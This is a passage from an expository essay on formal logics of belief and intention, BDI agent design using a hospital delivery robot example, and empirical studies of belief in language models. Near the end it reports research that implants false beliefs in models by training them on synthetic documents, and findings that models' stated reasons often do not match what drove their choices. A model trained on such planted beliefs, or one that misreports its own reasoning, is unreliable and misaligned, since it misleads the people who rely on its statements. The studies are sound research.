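| Reasonable Belief | Bp → ¬B¬Kp | If she believes p, she does not believe that she doesn't know p. |
| Supported Belief | Bp → ¬K¬Kp | If she believes p, she does not know that she doesn't know p. |

The first axiom implies the second. Ahrenbach rejects Stalnaker's stronger axiom, Bp → BKp, as overconfident. Combined with the principle that whatever is known is believed, that axiom would also restore positive introspection. Anyone who accepts Williamson's argument about margins for error has a reason to give up introspection, and so to consider these logics, apart from avoiding paradox.

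Ahrenbach's two logics solve only part of the problem. Both are inconsistent once the language contains a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not known", because they keep the principle that knowledge is true and the rule that whatever is provable is known, which are enough for Montague's argument. Ahrenbach designed the logics for agents who can consider such sentences, but he checks only whether the logics imply Löb's theorem. The belief half is in a better position, since Caie's two-world model shows that closure and consistency are compatible with β. To repair the knowledge half, Ahrenbach would have to restrict either the truth principle or the rule, and he is unwilling to give up the truth principle without a robust philosophical defence.

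### One predicate for every sentence

Gorbow allows self-reference and instead changes the principles about belief and knowledge. His systems are untyped, meaning a single predicate covers all of an agent's beliefs, including beliefs about its own beliefs. A typed system would have one predicate for beliefs about ordinary facts, another for beliefs about those beliefs, and so on, so no sentence could be about its own believability.

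His system for belief, DCB (for "deductively closed belief"), has a closure axiom and a self-referential axiom under which every agent believes whatever DCB can prove. This self-reference lets Gorbow define common belief, as the circular equivalence suggests. He then uses a technique based on Löb's theorem to prove that the definition picks out a single notion and that common belief is closed under deduction.

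DCB avoids Felix's contradiction partly by assuming less about believers. It permits an agent who believes every sentence, so it cannot prove that agents are consistent. It also permits an agent who believes exactly what DCB can prove. This agent does not believe that she is consistent, so she lacks the belief that led to Felix's contradiction.

Gorbow's second system, KT, adds knowledge and a truth predicate. Its version of the truth principle is that if an agent knows a sentence, the sentence is true. In ordinary English this is the same as Montague's assumption, but KT builds on a theory of truth in which we can infer λ from "λ is true" only after we have proved that λ is true. In line 1 of Montague's argument we only supposed that λ was known, so we cannot infer λ and the argument stops.

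Gorbow proves that KT is consistent, and he can state, as a single claim about all sentences, that knowledge requires truth. But we can no longer move freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true. Any consistent treatment of the liar in classical logic has to restrict that move somewhere, though it is hard to see what is wrong with it in ordinary reasoning about trains and marbles.

### Payor's lemma

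A result called Payor's lemma does part of the work of Löb's theorem without self-reference or positive introspection. It applies when we can prove that p would be true if the agent trusted her judgement about p:

**If B(Bp → p) → p is provable, then p is provable.**

The proof needs only axiom K and necessitation:

1. By elementary logic, p → (Bp → p).
2. By necessitation and K, Bp → B(Bp → p).
3. By line 2 and the starting assumption, Bp → p.
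4. By necessitation, B(Bp → p).
5. By line 4 and the starting assumption, p.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* discusses how both results could help agents cooperate. Let p be "Everyone in the group cooperates", and let B stand for provability in a system they all use. Suppose that, under a rule suggested by Andrew Critch, each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would lead everyone to cooperate. Then B(Bp → p) → p follows from this rule. If this is provable, Payor's lemma shows that they all cooperate, although none was told that the others would.

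The lemma does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Where the conditions for Löb's theorem hold, a program still cannot prove that its successor's conclusions are true in general. The lemma offers a different way to create a self-fulfilling belief. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that it may also adapt better to uncertainty, because cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because of small differences in what the agents' systems can prove. But the post does not yet give a decision procedure for agents who reason with probabilities.

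Neither theorem distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A comment on the post points out that if p is bad, an agent who makes p true because she believes it is bringing about an outcome she should have tried to prevent. Depositors do this when they withdraw their savings because they expect a bank run.

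## A delivery robot: reasoning about beliefs and intentions that were designed in

A hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It believes that the trip will drain its battery, and the only door to the ward may be locked. Unlike Ruth or Felix, the robot has a designer, who decided what it records, how it responds to new readings and when it gives up. We can therefore compare what a theory of belief and intention implies about the robot with how it works.

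### Belief worlds from the robot's internal state

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out a way to attribute knowledge to machines in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). They use an interpreted system, which describes every way a group of machines and their surroundings could behave over time. The robot's local state at any moment is everything recorded inside it, such as its sensor readings, battery level and orders. The robot knows p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system where the robot has the same local state.

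Suppose that a sensor on the door reports whether it is locked. The sensor either works or is stuck on "unlocked".

| State | Door | Sensor | Reading | How plausible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | unlocked | working | "unlocked" | more |
| b | locked | working | "locked" | more |
| c | locked | stuck | "unlocked" | less |
| d | unlocked | stuck | "unlocked" | less |

If the robot receives the reading "unlocked", the system could be in state a, c or d. The robot therefore knows only that the door is unlocked or the sensor is stuck.

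Knowledge in this sense is always true, so it cannot represent a robot that is mistaken. In the 1990s Nir Friedman and Halpern added a ranking of states by plausibility. The robot's belief worlds are then the most plausible of the states compatible with its local state. After the reading "unlocked", its only belief world is a, so it believes that the door is unlocked. If the actual state is c, this belief is false, even though the robot's software is working as designed.

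If the ranking is the same in every state, these beliefs satisfy KD45. There is always a most plausible state compatible with the robot's local state, so its beliefs are consistent. The robot has the same local state in all its belief worlds, so it has the same beliefs in all of them. This gives both kinds of introspection, even if the robot never examines its own memory.

The robot is also logically omniscient. Herzig and Lorini's course notes, *Individual and collective intentionality* (2009), call this idealisation inadequate for human agents but widely accepted in AI. They also distinguish an external perspective on belief, which describes the agent and the world together, from an internal one, which describes only what is in the agent's head. An interpreted system takes the external perspective, so the robot can believe all the consequences of its beliefs without having computed any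 of them.

The ranking may come from the observer too. If the designer never considered a stuck sensor, nothing in the robot ranks world a above world c. The robot drives to the door whenever the reading is "unlocked". An observer who ranked c first would have to say that the robot believes the door is locked and drives towards it anyway. That seems wrong because the trip would be pointless, but we can only call it pointless if we know what the robot is trying to do.

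When the robot reaches the door, the handle does not turn. Its local state now includes this fact, which rules out a and d. Only c is left, so the robot believes that the door is locked and the sensor is stuck. This is belief revision with a plausibility order, as in the black swan example. Herzig and Lorini mention a cruder rule that rejects any information contradicting the agent's beliefs. With that rule, the robot would still believe that the door was unlocked.

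### Intentions as commitments

The robot may have conflicting desires, for example to deliver the medicine and to keep its battery charged. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that what people do also depends on a third attitude, intention. As Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe his view, intentions are partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out, and they do not reduce to beliefs and desires. (BDI stands for "belief, desire, intention".)

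Bratman gave intentions three roles. An intention to deliver the medicine gives the robot the problem of how to get to the ward. It rules out incompatible plans, such as an errand on another floor at the same time. It also makes the robot check whether it has succeeded and try again if not. These roles matter most for agents with limited time to think, because a robot that reconsidered its whole schedule at every corner would take too long to make its deliveries.

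The first influential logic of intention came from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. They define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, using the notion of a persistent goal. The robot has a persistent goal that the medicine will be on the ward if:

1. It believes that the medicine is not there yet.
2. It has the goal that the medicine will be there later.
3. It will keep this goal at least until it believes that the medicine is there or that it never will be.

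To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes a robot that delivers the medicine by accident. In a relative version of the definition, the robot may also drop the goal if it stops believing the reason behind it, for example that the patient needs the medicine.

### Does the robot intend to drain its battery?

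The robot intends to deliver the medicine and believes that doing so will drain its battery. This should not imply that it intends to drain its battery. The usual example in the literature is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt, but does not intend to be in pain.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single timeline, and an agent has as goals whatever is true in all its goal worlds. These must be a subset of its belief worlds, so that it never aims at something it believes will not happen. This condition, called realism, has an unwelcome result:

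1. In every belief world where the robot delivers the medicine, its battery runs down.
2. The robot delivers the medicine in all its goal worlds, and these are all belief worlds.
3. So its battery runs down in all its goal worlds, and draining the battery is one of its goals.

By the same reasoning, the robot has the goal that the sun will rise, and every other fact about the future that it believes.

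Cohen and Levesque answer that draining the battery is a goal but need not be a persistent one. If the robot learned that the route had a charging strip, it would drop the goal of draining its battery and keep the goal of delivering the medicine. Rao and Georgeff object that the problem remains if the robot will always believe that deliveries drain its battery. If its designer stored this belief in read-only memory, the robot would then intend to drain its battery, but it might not if the belief were stored in an editable file.

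Rao and Georgeff's logic treats belief, goal and intention as three separate attitudes, each with its own accessibility relation. They use "goals" for desires that an agent has chosen and that are consistent with one another. Each world is a time tree, with one past and many possible futures. The branches represent the agent's choices, and the use of several trees represents its uncertainty about the facts. Something is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them.

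Rao and Georgeff replace realism with a condition they call strong realism. For every belief world, there must be a goal world formed by cutting off some or none of its branches. For every goal world, there must be an intention world formed in the same way. The agent thus narrows the futures it believes are open to it, first to the ones it wants and then to the ones it is committed to.

The robot needs only a few small trees:

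| World | Type | Branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b1 | belief | (1) deliver, battery drained; (2) stay, battery charged |
| g1 | goal and intention | deliver, battery drained |
| g2 | goal and intention | deliver, battery charged |

We get g1 by cutting the second branch from b1. We can't get g2 from b1, but the condition allows additional goal worlds. The robot delivers the medicine in both g1 and g2, so delivery is one of its goals and intentions. The battery runs down only in g1, so draining it is neither a goal nor an intention, however firmly or permanently the robot believes that delivery drains the battery. The robot can still use that belief in planning, for example by booking a charging point for the return trip, just as the dental patient can take a painkiller with her.

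However, the robot believes g2 is impossible, and the logic allows such worlds but doesn't require them. Rao and Georgeff prove only that an agent *can* intend something without intending its side effects. If the modeller left out g2, the robot would intend to drain its battery.

Adding goal worlds also blocks inferences we want to keep. Suppose the robot believes that it can reach the ward only through the door. If we add a goal world where it gets there some other way, it intends to deliver the medicine without intending to go through the door. Weatherson's traveller makes the same mistake, intending to catch a flight but not to take the bus to the airport. The logic does not distinguish a side effect from a necessary means, because the agent believes both must accompany what it intends.

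Some unwanted intentions remain. Rao and Georgeff keep axiom K and necessitation for all three attitudes, so intentions are closed under logical consequence:

| Situation | Must the robot intend to drain its battery? |
| --- | --- |
| It intends to deliver and believes that delivery drains the battery. | no |
| It will also always believe this. | no |
| It intends to deliver and intends that if it delivers, the battery runs down. | yes |
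| It intends to deliver, and "If it delivers, the battery runs down" is a theorem of the logic. | yes |

The last row is a problem for designers who might write the laws of physics into the logic as axioms, because the robot would then intend those laws. It also intends every logical truth, such as that the door is locked or it isn't. If it intends to deliver the medicine, it intends to deliver the medicine or set fire to the ward. Rao and Georgeff mention that giving up K and necessitation would partly solve the problem of logical omniscience, but keep the standard rules in this paper.

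### Three kinds of commitment at a locked door

Having an intention now does not guarantee that the robot will still have it in five minutes. Rao and Georgeff therefore add a rule about when an agent may drop an intention, and compare three versions:

| Commitment | The robot keeps its intention until |
| --- | --- |
| Blind | it believes that the medicine is on the ward |
| Single-minded | it believes this, or no longer believes that delivery is possible |
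| Open-minded | it believes this, or no longer has delivery as a goal |

In symbols, with ◇p for "p will eventually be true" and U for "until", the rule for single-minded commitment is

**INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)))**

This "until" allows the intention to last forever, but a separate axiom requires every intention to end at some point.

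Suppose the robot is at the door and the handle does not turn. If it believes that a nurse with a key may come by, delivery is still possible, and both a blind and a single-minded robot keep the intention. If it comes to believe that nobody can open the door, a single-minded robot drops the intention. If a nurse cancels the order, delivery is still possible, so only an open-minded robot may drop the intention, and the other two will deliver the medicine anyway.

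A blindly committed robot is in a stranger position than its name suggests, because of strong realism:

1. Suppose that it intends that the medicine will inevitably reach the ward. Then this happens on every branch of every intention world.
2. Every belief world contains the branches of at least one intention world. So in every belief world there is a branch where the medicine reaches the ward, and the robot believes that delivery is possible.
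3. It keeps the intention until it believes that the medicine is there. Until then it must go on believing that delivery is possible, whatever happens at the door.
4. No intention lasts forever, so it must eventually believe that the medicine is there.

If the door stays locked and there is no other way in, this last belief is false. Blind commitment constrains the robot's beliefs as well as its persistence, and forces it into wishful thinking. A programmer could easily build a robot that recorded "No way in" and kept trying the handle, but that robot would violate strong realism. Rao and Georgeff call an agent competent if its beliefs are always true. A competent robot with blind commitment therefore could not intend to deliver medicine to a ward it can never enter.

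Strong realism also causes a problem for a robot that is unsure whether the door is locked. If the robot considers it possible that the door is locked and that there is no other way in, then in one of its belief worlds the medicine never reaches the ward. By the second step of the argument, it cannot intend to deliver the medicine, although people often intend to do things they are not sure they can do. The robot avoids this problem at the start of its trip only because the plausibility ranking makes it certain that the door is unlocked. An unsure robot could still intend to *try* the door, since the logic distinguishes succeeding, failing and not trying.

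Rao and Georgeff find it particularly interesting to mix strategies so that an agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. The robot would accept a cancelled order, but once it had chosen a corridor, it would not reconsider while that corridor was still an option. This seems sensible for a hospital, though a designer might want to let the robot switch if a much shorter route opened up.

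### Predicting what the robot will do

An observer who knows the robot's beliefs, current intentions and commitment rule can predict, as it approaches the door, that it will try the handle. This follows from one of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, which states that an agent that intends a simple action will attempt it. She can predict the attempt even if she knows that the sensor is stuck, because what the robot tries depends on its beliefs, although the actual state of the door determines whether it succeeds.

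After the handle fails to turn, the observer also needs to know the robot's plausibility ranking. Suppose we add a fifth state, where the door is unlocked and the sensor works, but the handle has jammed. If the robot ranks this state as more plausible than c, it will believe that the handle has jammed and may try again. If it ranks c higher, it will believe that the door is locked, and a single-minded robot will then give up if it also believes that nobody can let it in. Two robots that start with the same beliefs and the same commitment rule can therefore behave differently at the door.

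Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intends. A single-minded agent will too if it keeps believing until then that success is possible, and an open-minded agent will if it keeps the goal until then. These theorems cover only what the agent believes, so a robot with a faulty room scanner could leave the medicine in a cupboard and still satisfy all of them. To conclude that the medicine will actually reach the ward, the observer has to assume that the robot is competent, a condition that Rao and Georgeff admit is often difficult for real agents to meet.

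They also admit that these theorems are less useful than one would like. The proofs never use the axiom that intentions lead to attempts, so the conclusions would follow even if the agent did not act on its intentions. Another theorem shows that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and, after each one, still believes what it expected to believe. But the second condition rules out surprises, so the theorem no longer applies once the handle fails to turn.

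The robot can also use this theorem, which helps with a puzzle Drew McDermott described in 1982. In the puzzle, an agent forms a plan, predicts that it will succeed, and then drops it because the problem seems solved. Rao and Georgeff's robot believes it will succeed *if* it carries out its intended actions, so the prediction gives it no reason to stop.

### Programs with beliefs and intentions

Engineers were building such agents before these logics existed. The Procedural Reasoning System dates from the 1980s, and dMARS succeeded it. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) reports that theory and implementation had proceeded "with little or no connection between them".

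Beliefs in these programs are much simpler than sets of possible worlds. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the programs store only basic facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" and no "if... then". The robot could store "The door is unlocked", but it could not store what it knows in the interpreted system, which is that either the door is unlocked or the sensor is stuck.

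In 1996 Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L), a programming language based on the existing systems. Jason, by Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner, is a widely used implementation of an extended version. A plan for the robot could look like this:

```
+!delivered(medicine) : charged(battery) & not locked(door)
   <- !at(ward); unload(medicine).
```

The first part is the event that triggers the plan, a new goal to have the medicine delivered. The part after the colon is the context, which must hold when the robot selects the plan. The second line gives the steps. The first, `!at(ward)`, is a subgoal that needs its own plan, and the second is an action.

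In Jason, `not locked(door)` is true if the robot has no stored belief that the door is locked. The programmer can write `~locked(door)` instead, which requires a stored belief that the door is *not* locked. This is the difference between not believing a claim and believing its negation. A robot that has received no reading sets off under the first condition but waits under the second. By default, Jason lets the robot store both `locked(door)` and `~locked(door)`, so the programmer has to keep its beliefs consistent.

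*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the typical cycle of such an agent. The agent takes in sensor readings, updates its beliefs, generates possible goals, and filters out the unrealistic ones. It then selects a plan for the remaining goals and acts. In most systems, the programmer has written all the plans in advance.

An intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of partly completed plans. While the robot is on its way, the stack contains the delivery plan and, on top of it, the plan for getting to the ward. The stack includes going through the door, as a step in getting to the ward, but not draining the battery, because no plan has that as a goal or an action. The program therefore distinguishes means from side effects, which the logic of time trees did not, because a stack is a list and can include one thing without including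 another that always accompanies it. The disadvantage is that the robot checks the battery only if the programmer includes a check, as in the context above, and even then only when it selects the plan.

A Jason agent has no commitment axiom. It pursues an intention until the plan finishes or a step fails, and after a failure it looks for a recovery plan. In 2006 Hübner, Bordini and Michael Wooldridge published templates for programming blind, single-minded or open-minded commitment. The logic is useful here as a specification of the behaviour each template should produce.

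Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that theories of intention should start from the needs of a planning program and not from the everyday meaning of "intend". On his view, an agent has a database of its beliefs and the actions it plans to take at particular times, and the theorist has to explain how the database stays consistent. If the robot plans to open a door at 14:05 and then learns that the door will be locked at that time, it has to remove or change the planned action, along with any later actions that depend on it. Revising intentions is then the same kind of problem as revising beliefs, which Rao and Georgeff left for other work.

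In a 2017 paper, Andreas Herzig, Emiliano Lorini and two colleagues criticised both traditions, the logics for neglecting planning and the programs for weak reasoning. For example, the logics lack refinement, the process by which an agent turns a general intention into more specific ones. The robot starts with "Deliver the medicine" and later adds "Take the lift" and "Open the door". In Rao and Georgeff's logic it can have all three intentions, but the logic doesn't record that the last two are means to the first. If someone cancels the order, the robot therefore has no reason within the logic to drop the last two.

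### Rules that depend on beliefs

Robots also have to follow rules, and a rule may apply only in situations that the robot cannot fully observe. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) combines KD45 with obligations and prohibitions. Each rule has a condition, which can mention what an agent believes, and a weight for how serious a violation is. The agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight.

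In their example, an emergency vehicle is behind a self-driving car. One rule, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car believes the emergency vehicle is approaching but has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Violations if there is a cyclist | Violations if there is none | Worst case |
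| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case that the car's beliefs allow, so the subjectively best decision is not to move. If there is in fact no cyclist, the objectively best decision is to move right.

They prove that the two perspectives agree if the rules are *local* and the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts are true. Local mainly means that the rules' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs. In a local version of the example, the car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, but must not move right if it has not ruled one out. A car that has not ruled out a cyclist therefore violates no rule by not moving, whether or not there is a cyclist.

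This removes the disagreement by changing the rules. The car is no better informed, and if there is no cyclist, it still blocks an ambulance needlessly. The same could happen at the ward if the hospital forbids the robot to push against a door that it *believes* is locked. With the sensor stuck on "unlocked", the robot may push against a locked door and still comply. Local rules are useful for telling a machine what to do, but a hospital that wants to know how often its doors get damaged needs rules about the doors themselves, not about the robot's beliefs.

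The choice of belief operator also affects what a rule permits. A car that is unsure whether there is a cyclist may move right under "Do not move right if you believe that there is a cyclist", but not under "Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". Engesser and Ciabattoni also allow obligations only for basic claims and for other norms. This prevents an obligation to deliver the medicine from implying an obligation to either deliver it or set fire to the ward. Rao and Georgeff's logic still permits this inference for intentions.

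For local rules, Engesser and Ciabattoni give a polynomial-time translation of the search for the best decision into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem. MaxSAT is hard in the worst case, but existing programs solve many practical instances efficiently. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so its speed on realistic problems is unknown.

### Measuring intention from behaviour

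After an accident, investigators may have a record of what a machine did but no list of its intentions. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) presents a method he and his coauthors first published in 2023 for assessing intention in such cases. The model is a Markov decision process, where each action leads to various states with known probabilities. The agent's *agency* over an event is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that an agent in that situation could give it. The *intention quotient* measures where the event's probability under the agent's actual policy falls in that range, on a linear scale from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. High values of both are evidence that the agent intended the event.

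Suppose the best policy would get the medicine to the ward with probability 0.9, staying in the pharmacy would give 0, and the robot's policy gives 0.81. The robot's agency and intention quotient are then both 0.9. These values fit what we know about the robot.

But the side-effect problem returns. Suppose that the probability of draining the battery could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1, and that the robot's policy gives 0.95. The intention quotient for draining the battery is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is higher than the quotient for delivering the medicine. To separate the side effect from the intended result, we have to consider other situations, and Cano Córdoba's method includes generating such counterfactual cases. If there were a charging strip on the route and the robot used it, the probability of draining the battery might fall to 0.1 and its quotient to about 0.05, while the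 quotient for delivery stayed high. This turns Cohen and Levesque's idea that an agent is not committed to its side effects into a test of behaviour. Like their definition, the test cannot separate an intended result from a side effect if the two occur together in every situation we can construct.

### Learned components

Designers increasingly replace parts of these agents with machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini's survey classifies such systems by which part of the belief-desire-intention cycle the learned component replaces. For example, a neural network might recognise locked doors from camera images, and a language model might propose plans that no programmer wrote.

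Agiollo and Omicini's survey also includes agents whose designers never mention beliefs. Many agents built on language models store a description of their surroundings as text, which the survey treats as the agent's beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini endorse a warning by Ricci and colleagues against "eliminativism", the tendency to drop notions such as belief and intention because the learned components seem to work without them. Their concern is mainly about software engineering. An engineer who wants to know why the robot is waiting at a door can inspect a stored belief or an intention stack, but if one trained network does everything, there may be nothing comparable to inspect. Calling the stored text "beliefs" does not settle whether the system uses it as beliefs, a question the next section discusses for language models.

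Even a single learned component can undermine the original design. Suppose a neural network replaces the door sensor. The sensor reported "locked" or "unlocked", but the network reports a probability, and the robot's plans still need a yes or a no. The designer therefore adds a rule to store "This door is unlocked" whenever the probability is at least 0.95. This rule applies the Lockean thesis, which leads to the preface paradox. If a route has ten doors, each with an independent 0.95 probability of being unlocked, the robot selects a plan that needs all ten to be unlocked, although the probability that they all are is only about 0.6.

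## Language models: testing whether a trained system has beliefs and intentions

The hospital robot's designer decided which sensor reading would count as which belief, but nobody made such decisions for a language model. Its developers adjust billions of numerical weights until the network predicts text well, then adjust them further so that it gives answers people rate highly. No part of the resulting network is labelled "beliefs", so we have to infer the model's belief worlds from its answers, choices or internal activity.

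Different measures of a model's beliefs can disagree. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and reports a 60% probability of kidney disease, but refuses a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. Someone who had a credence of 0.6 and cared only about points would take that bet. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small program that predicts from a network's internal activity whether a sentence is true. The probe might classify "This patient has kidney disease" as false. It would then be unclear which of the three results, if any, reflects the model's belief about the patient.

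KaBLE and RecToM tested whether models can keep track of other people's beliefs, while the experiments below mostly test whether models have beliefs of their own.

### Four conditions and a log

In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet, at least to a good degree, before we call it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It mostly matches the facts on subjects where the model has had good information.
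- **Coherence.** Its verdicts on related sentences fit together.
- **Uniformity.** It works the same way across subjects, so a method for reading it from sentences about cities also works for sentences about drugs.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, so changing the representation changes the model's answers to match.

A probe can identify true sentences accurately without detecting belief, because many other properties of sentences correlate with truth. For example, it may be detecting which sentences are common in the training text. In a 2023 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for true sentences could fail when the sentences contained "not". A representation can also be accurate but have no effect on the model's answers, if other parts of the network produce them.

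Coherence is the condition closest to doxastic logic. A model whose credences obey the laws of probability never believes both p and not-p if its belief threshold is above one half. But like Nora, it may not believe the conjunction of its beliefs, so it can be perfectly coherent and still violate closure. Perfect coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, so researchers can only measure how far any real network falls short of it.

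In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers set a more ambitious goal, which he called thought logging. A thought log would record a system's propositional attitudes (such as its beliefs, degrees of confidence and goals) as they change. One entry might be "Believes that the patient has kidney disease, 0.6", and another "Has the goal of recommending a cheap test". An auditor could use the log to check whether a system that gave bad advice had believed the advice was bad.

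Chalmers argued that existing methods supply only parts of a log of a model's beliefs. Probes test only propositions somebody thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate components, mostly find concepts such as "kidney" rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning does contain whole propositions, but it may leave out what produced the answer. The log would also have to be selective, because an agent that believes everything that follows from its beliefs has infinitely many of them.

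### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. It does not examine the network's internals. The test suits interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

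Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model decides whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it reads a transcript of Werewolf and judges whether a certain player is secretly the werewolf. In the scientific cases, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average.

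Each case had 16 prompts. Three were questions about how probable the claim was, and one was a request for a plain decision. The other twelve formed four groups of three, and the prompts in each group should lead to the same choice. For example, one prompt was an instruction to act if the probability was at least 20%. In another, a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, acting was a bet that would win four points or lose one.

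Smolin and Wilder then supposed that all 16 answers depended on a single number from 0 to 1, the model's degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They also required that a higher degree of belief always make the model more likely to act. Without such a restriction, the test would be too easy to pass, because a single real number can encode any pattern of answers.

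For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate for a type of instruction and an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the method. In these models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did worse on all these measures. They also often needed a higher degree of belief to place a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, a gap that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

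The experiment also bears on what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of one network with the same training and evidence can therefore disagree because they have reasoned differently, and a thought log for the network as a whole would not record that difference.

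A simple risk calculator would pass this test perfectly if it worked out a probability of kidney disease and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. An interpretationist can either accept that the calculator has one very limited belief or require success over a much wider range of actions before attributing beliefs. Smolin and Wilder prompt models for single choices about one yes-or-no question, so they do not test whether a model combines several beliefs to draw conclusions.

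### The reasons a model gives

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' choices with the reasons they gave. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and said which attribute had mattered most. Each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

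Freedman and Toni used 400 problems on each of three themes to estimate how much weight a model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. But the attribute the model named had contributed most, according to the weights, in only 61.0% of cases.

The model's report differed from the weights 42% of the time when two attributes had contributed almost equally, and 11% of the time when one had clearly contributed more. For 314 of the mismatches, Freedman and Toni also removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the attribute that had contributed most according to the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

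They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs" in a weak sense limited to such decisions. The term comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour, whatever the system is like inside.

This study asks for a different kind of report from Smolin and Wilder's, so its result need not conflict with their finding that a capable model's own report is nearly all an observer needs. A model can answer "How probable is it that this patient has kidney disease?" by considering the patient, but "Which attribute mattered most?" is about what caused the model's own choice. Even an agent with perfect positive introspection could get that wrong, because knowing what you believe is different from knowing which belief led to your choice. The weights are also closer to preferences than to beliefs, since they measure how much a model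 cares about safety rather than how safe it thinks a drug is.

Model capability may explain part of the difference too. Freedman and Toni tested only fairly small models, and the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study also gave less informative reports.

### Beliefs under pressure

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, look inside the network. They adapt Leitgeb's theory, which counts a belief as stable if it would survive learning anything the agent does not disbelieve. Their graded version measures how much of that information it would survive:

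1. A probe reads the network's activity for a statement such as "The city of Surat is located in India" and gives probabilities for three verdicts: true, false and neither. (The examples of "neither" use invented names, such as the city of "Norminsk".)
2. If "true" is the most probable verdict, the statement counts as a belief. If "false" is, it counts as a disbelief.
3. A probe then reads the activity for sentences of the form "Given x, p", where p is a belief and x is any other statement the model does not disbelieve.
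4. The stability of p is the share of these sentences for which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability that any of the model's beliefs has.

They applied this to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of drugs. In each subject, a belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

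Dies and colleagues tested whether stability matters in conversation by pairing beliefs that were about equally probable but differed in stability, then challenging models three times about each belief. Confidence in the less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were typically only one to three percentage points, and the margin of error included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

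A low stability score is hard to interpret because it may mean that irrelevant premises disturb the network rather than that the belief has weak support. Most pairs of statements about cities concern two different cities, and for an ideal believer the location of Oslo has no bearing on the location of Surat. The threshold can also be as low as one third, whereas Leitgeb's is always above one half. Dies and colleagues treat the probe's output as an estimate of support rather than as the model's true credence, and note that the absolute scores depend on the measuring method.

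In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues asked how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them. A model implanted with the claim that most European swans are black might repeat it when asked about swans but still describe a white one in a story about a Danish lake. Slocum and colleagues counted a belief as deep if the model applied it to questions several logical steps away, kept it when challenged and when checking its own answers, and represented it internally the same way as genuine knowledge.

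Neither stating the claim in the prompt nor directly editing the weights produced deep belief. Further training on many artificial documents consistent with the claim often did. Even then, claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. Where the training worked, the model held a falsehood much as it holds what it has learned about the real world. The stability and depth of a belief therefore show how firmly a model holds it, but not whether the model has good evidence for it.

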